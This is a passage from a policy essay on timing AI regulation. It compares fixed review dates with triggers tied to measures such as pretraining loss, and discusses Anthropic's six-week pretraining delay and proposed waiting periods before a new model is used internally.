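A regulator who writes a rule for AI can set a date for reviewing it, or require a review when some measure of AI or the economy reaches a certain level. A date is easy to plan for, but nobody knows how much will have changed by then.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) gives an example. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and at a rate of 0.156 a year after that. At the faster rate, a yearly review would have to cover about seven times as much change as before, while a review after every fall of 0.022 would come about every 51 days instead of once a year.

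Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a trigger of this kind. AI companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) is eager to work on shared measures but warns that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

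The choice of measure also affects how often a trigger fires, so two sensible measures could give a regulator very different review schedules. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was falling seven times faster, while METR estimated that capabilities were advancing only about twice as fast as before. These figures don't contradict each other, because METR was studying Anthropic and comparing different periods.

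Companies could also manipulate a trigger. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model would have an infinitely bad score if it never produced the letter Z, however capable it was. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one.

A trigger must also fire early enough for people to act. If the measured quantity grows exponentially, then

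trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(response time / doubling time)

Suppose a regulator considers some METR time horizon dangerous and needs eight months to respond. If horizons double every 3.6 months, it should start responding when they reach 21% of the dangerous level. If they started doubling every 1.8 months, it would have to start at 4.6%, and a regulator that still waited for 21% would have only four months.

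Total output is a poor trigger for rules about dangerous AI, because people might lose control of AI before growth accelerates. Output would be a better trigger for rules about tax or competition. Such a law could require a review after four years or once output has grown by 15%, whichever comes first. At 3.5% annual growth, both conditions are met at about the same time. At 30% the review comes after about six months, and at 100% after less than eleven weeks. The four-year date ensures a review even if output stagnates or the statistics miss AI's effects.

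Officials may fail to act whether a decision is tied to a date or a trigger. Between 1995 and 2014, US federal agencies missed more than 1,400 deadlines set by Congress, over half of the total. Wu (2025) notes in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* that scholars have focused on stricter enforcement, such as "hammer provisions", which bring a default rule into force if the agency does nothing. A strict default would be especially useful in a fast-growing economy because it protects people while the agency is still deciding.

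### What a safety team can learn, and when

An AI company's safety team needs to find a new model's dangerous faults before the company relies on it, but some faults appear only after extensive use. Patel (2026) therefore proposes, in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, that a company release each model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor.

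Evidence from use follows neither the calendar nor the count of doublings exactly. Suppose people will discover a fault after ten times as much use as AI systems now get in a year. The date of discovery depends on how fast use is growing:

| Use doubles every | Time until people discover the fault | Growth in use by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 8.6 years | 1.3-fold (0.4 doublings) |
| 1 year | 3.0 years | 7.9-fold (3.0 doublings) |
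| 3 months | 1.2 years | 29-fold (4.8 doublings) |

With faster growth, people discover the fault sooner in calendar time but after more doublings, when they depend on AI much more. If understanding and fixing it then takes a year of human thought, AI use doubles once more in the second row and four more times in the third. AI systems might do much of that thinking in a week, but people would need some way to check their conclusions.

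A team looking for rare faults should count hours of use, but a team looking for faults that develop slowly needs a minimum number of days, because running a thousand copies at once can't show how one copy behaves after three months. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies use a new model only for safety tests during a fixed waiting period. The period would start at 10 days and possibly rise to 90, because problems with long tasks, memory or large groups of agents are harder to find in a short test.

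### An agreement meant to last fifty years

If several countries agree to limit AI for fifty years, the agreement has to survive two and a half doublings at today's growth rate. If output doubles every year, the agreement has to survive fifty doublings, which would take a thousand years at today's rate. Hanson counted only about 26 doublings in the two million years up to 1998. Growth would almost certainly slow before fifty doublings had multiplied output a quadrillion times, but the first decade could still bring ten.

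The people involved would change much less. Fifty years is only a little longer than a working life, so some of the youngest negotiators might live to see the agreement expire. But its terms would become outdated far sooner. A fixed annual payment to a country would halve relative to the world economy with every doubling, while a fixed share of output would keep its relative value.

Faster growth also makes an agreement harder to sustain, because a country that complies falls behind a cheating rival in fewer years. By the earlier calculation for firms that spend part of their income on people, a country that gives up a tenth of its income to comply would lose most of its position to the rival after about 60 doublings. That takes 1,200 years at today's growth rate and 60 years at one doubling a year. A cost of 1% would hardly matter over fifty years at either speed. An agreement that costs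 this little is much more likely to last, provided that cheating brings no military advantage.

### Six weeks or two days?

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its next model (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, so the delay combines a date with a condition.

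Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The two measure time to different deadlines. For Anthropic's security and alignment staff, the deadline is the start of pretraining, so they get six more weeks to prepare for that run. Lifland's deadline is the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so a run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have discovered since November. Legislators and everyone else preparing for dangerous AI therefore get only a few extra days.

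Amodei judges the delay by its effect on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. He writes that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay could erase much of a company's lead. A lead of the same length is also a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Three months is 0.8 doublings of the METR time horizon at the recent pace, and would be 1.7 if horizons doubled twice as often.

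A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might just have finished one pretraining run and moved on to later stages of training as usual. Another replied that someone would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. Outsiders could know for sure only if they saw how Anthropic used its computers.

In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect on superintelligence, also using a model from the AI Futures Project:

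| Measure | Effect in Lifland's account (median) | Delay to superintelligence in Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities 2–3 days later | Not estimated |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research about 2 months later, nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days (for 60 days) |

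A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay because it applies to every model and slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. A wait fixed in calendar days also slows progress more when progress is faster. For example, suppose that research goes twice as fast when the AI system doing it is twice as capable, and that a rule keeps the system in use 60 days behind the newest one. If capability would otherwise double every year, the rule lengthens each doubling by about 11%. If it would otherwise double every month, each doubling takes two months, because the system in use is always half as capable as the newest.

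The wait still looks short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei, in his earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), argued could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day promise to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The modelled delays all come from one group's model of AI progress, so they are not independent estimates. Even so, a single six-week delay seems unlikely to give anyone outside Anthropic much time while the rest of its research continues.

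### Slowing the change, responding faster or deciding in advance

In the earlier example, the country that needed four years to set up a public fund was one year short. It could make up that year by slowing growth so that each doubling took 16 months instead of 12, by finishing the work in three years, or by doing a year of the work before the three doublings began.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main cost | Main objection |
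|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing the change | Calendar time per doubling | Later benefits, a smaller lead over rivals | Progress may catch up quickly afterwards |
| Responding faster | Calendar time the task needs | Staff and tools, less scrutiny | People still need time to deliberate and agree |
| Deciding in advance | When people do the work | Effort spent on problems that never arise | Early preparation teaches little |

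Slowing the change gives everyone more time, including people who don't know they need it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. A successful slowdown makes the agreement behind it easier to keep, because the agreement has to last through fewer economic doublings. If the delay kept the world economy growing at 3.5% a year, there would be only 0.7 doublings by 2040, compared with about 14 if output doubled every year.

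A slowdown makes people wait longer for new medicines and other benefits, and rivals may not slow down. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Larsen and colleagues add that companies may keep discovering better methods during a slowdown without using them, so AI could catch up very quickly if the limits end. They still favour limits, because a later rush makes a slowdown harmful only if it does more damage than the extra time prevents. Hanson worries instead that progress might never recover. He thinks fear of accidents kept nuclear power from achieving most of its potential for seventy years, and that a slowdown in AI could end the same way.

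Responding faster avoids these drawbacks. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Governments could respond faster by hiring experts before they need them. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND recommends building regulatory expertise and giving decision-makers better information. These measures would help at any growth rate, so they are worthwhile even for someone who doubts that growth will accelerate. People would still need time to argue and reach agreement.

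RAND also recommends that governments prepare emergency plans before a crisis. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* argues for early groundwork on slowing AI, which would need cooperation between companies and eventually between governments. Without that groundwork, they might fail to coordinate at all or have to use much worse methods. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already make American companies slow down with very little preparation. Both could be right, since one government can give orders to its own companies much sooner than several governments can agree on a treaty and learn to verify it.

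Hanson objects that people can't prepare for systems they know almost nothing about. He argues that someone in 1500 could have done little to work out how to control twentieth-century organisations and weapons, so he advises waiting for concrete signs of trouble. This is a strong argument against designing detailed technical safeguards decades ahead. It is weaker in late 2026, when safety teams can test AI systems that already do research.

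It also applies less to decisions about authority. A government in 1500 could have decided who may declare war and whose consent they need, even though it could not have designed a safety test for a nuclear reactor. Today's legislators can decide who may order a company to stop a training run, what evidence that person needs and how long the order lasts before a court or parliament must confirm it.
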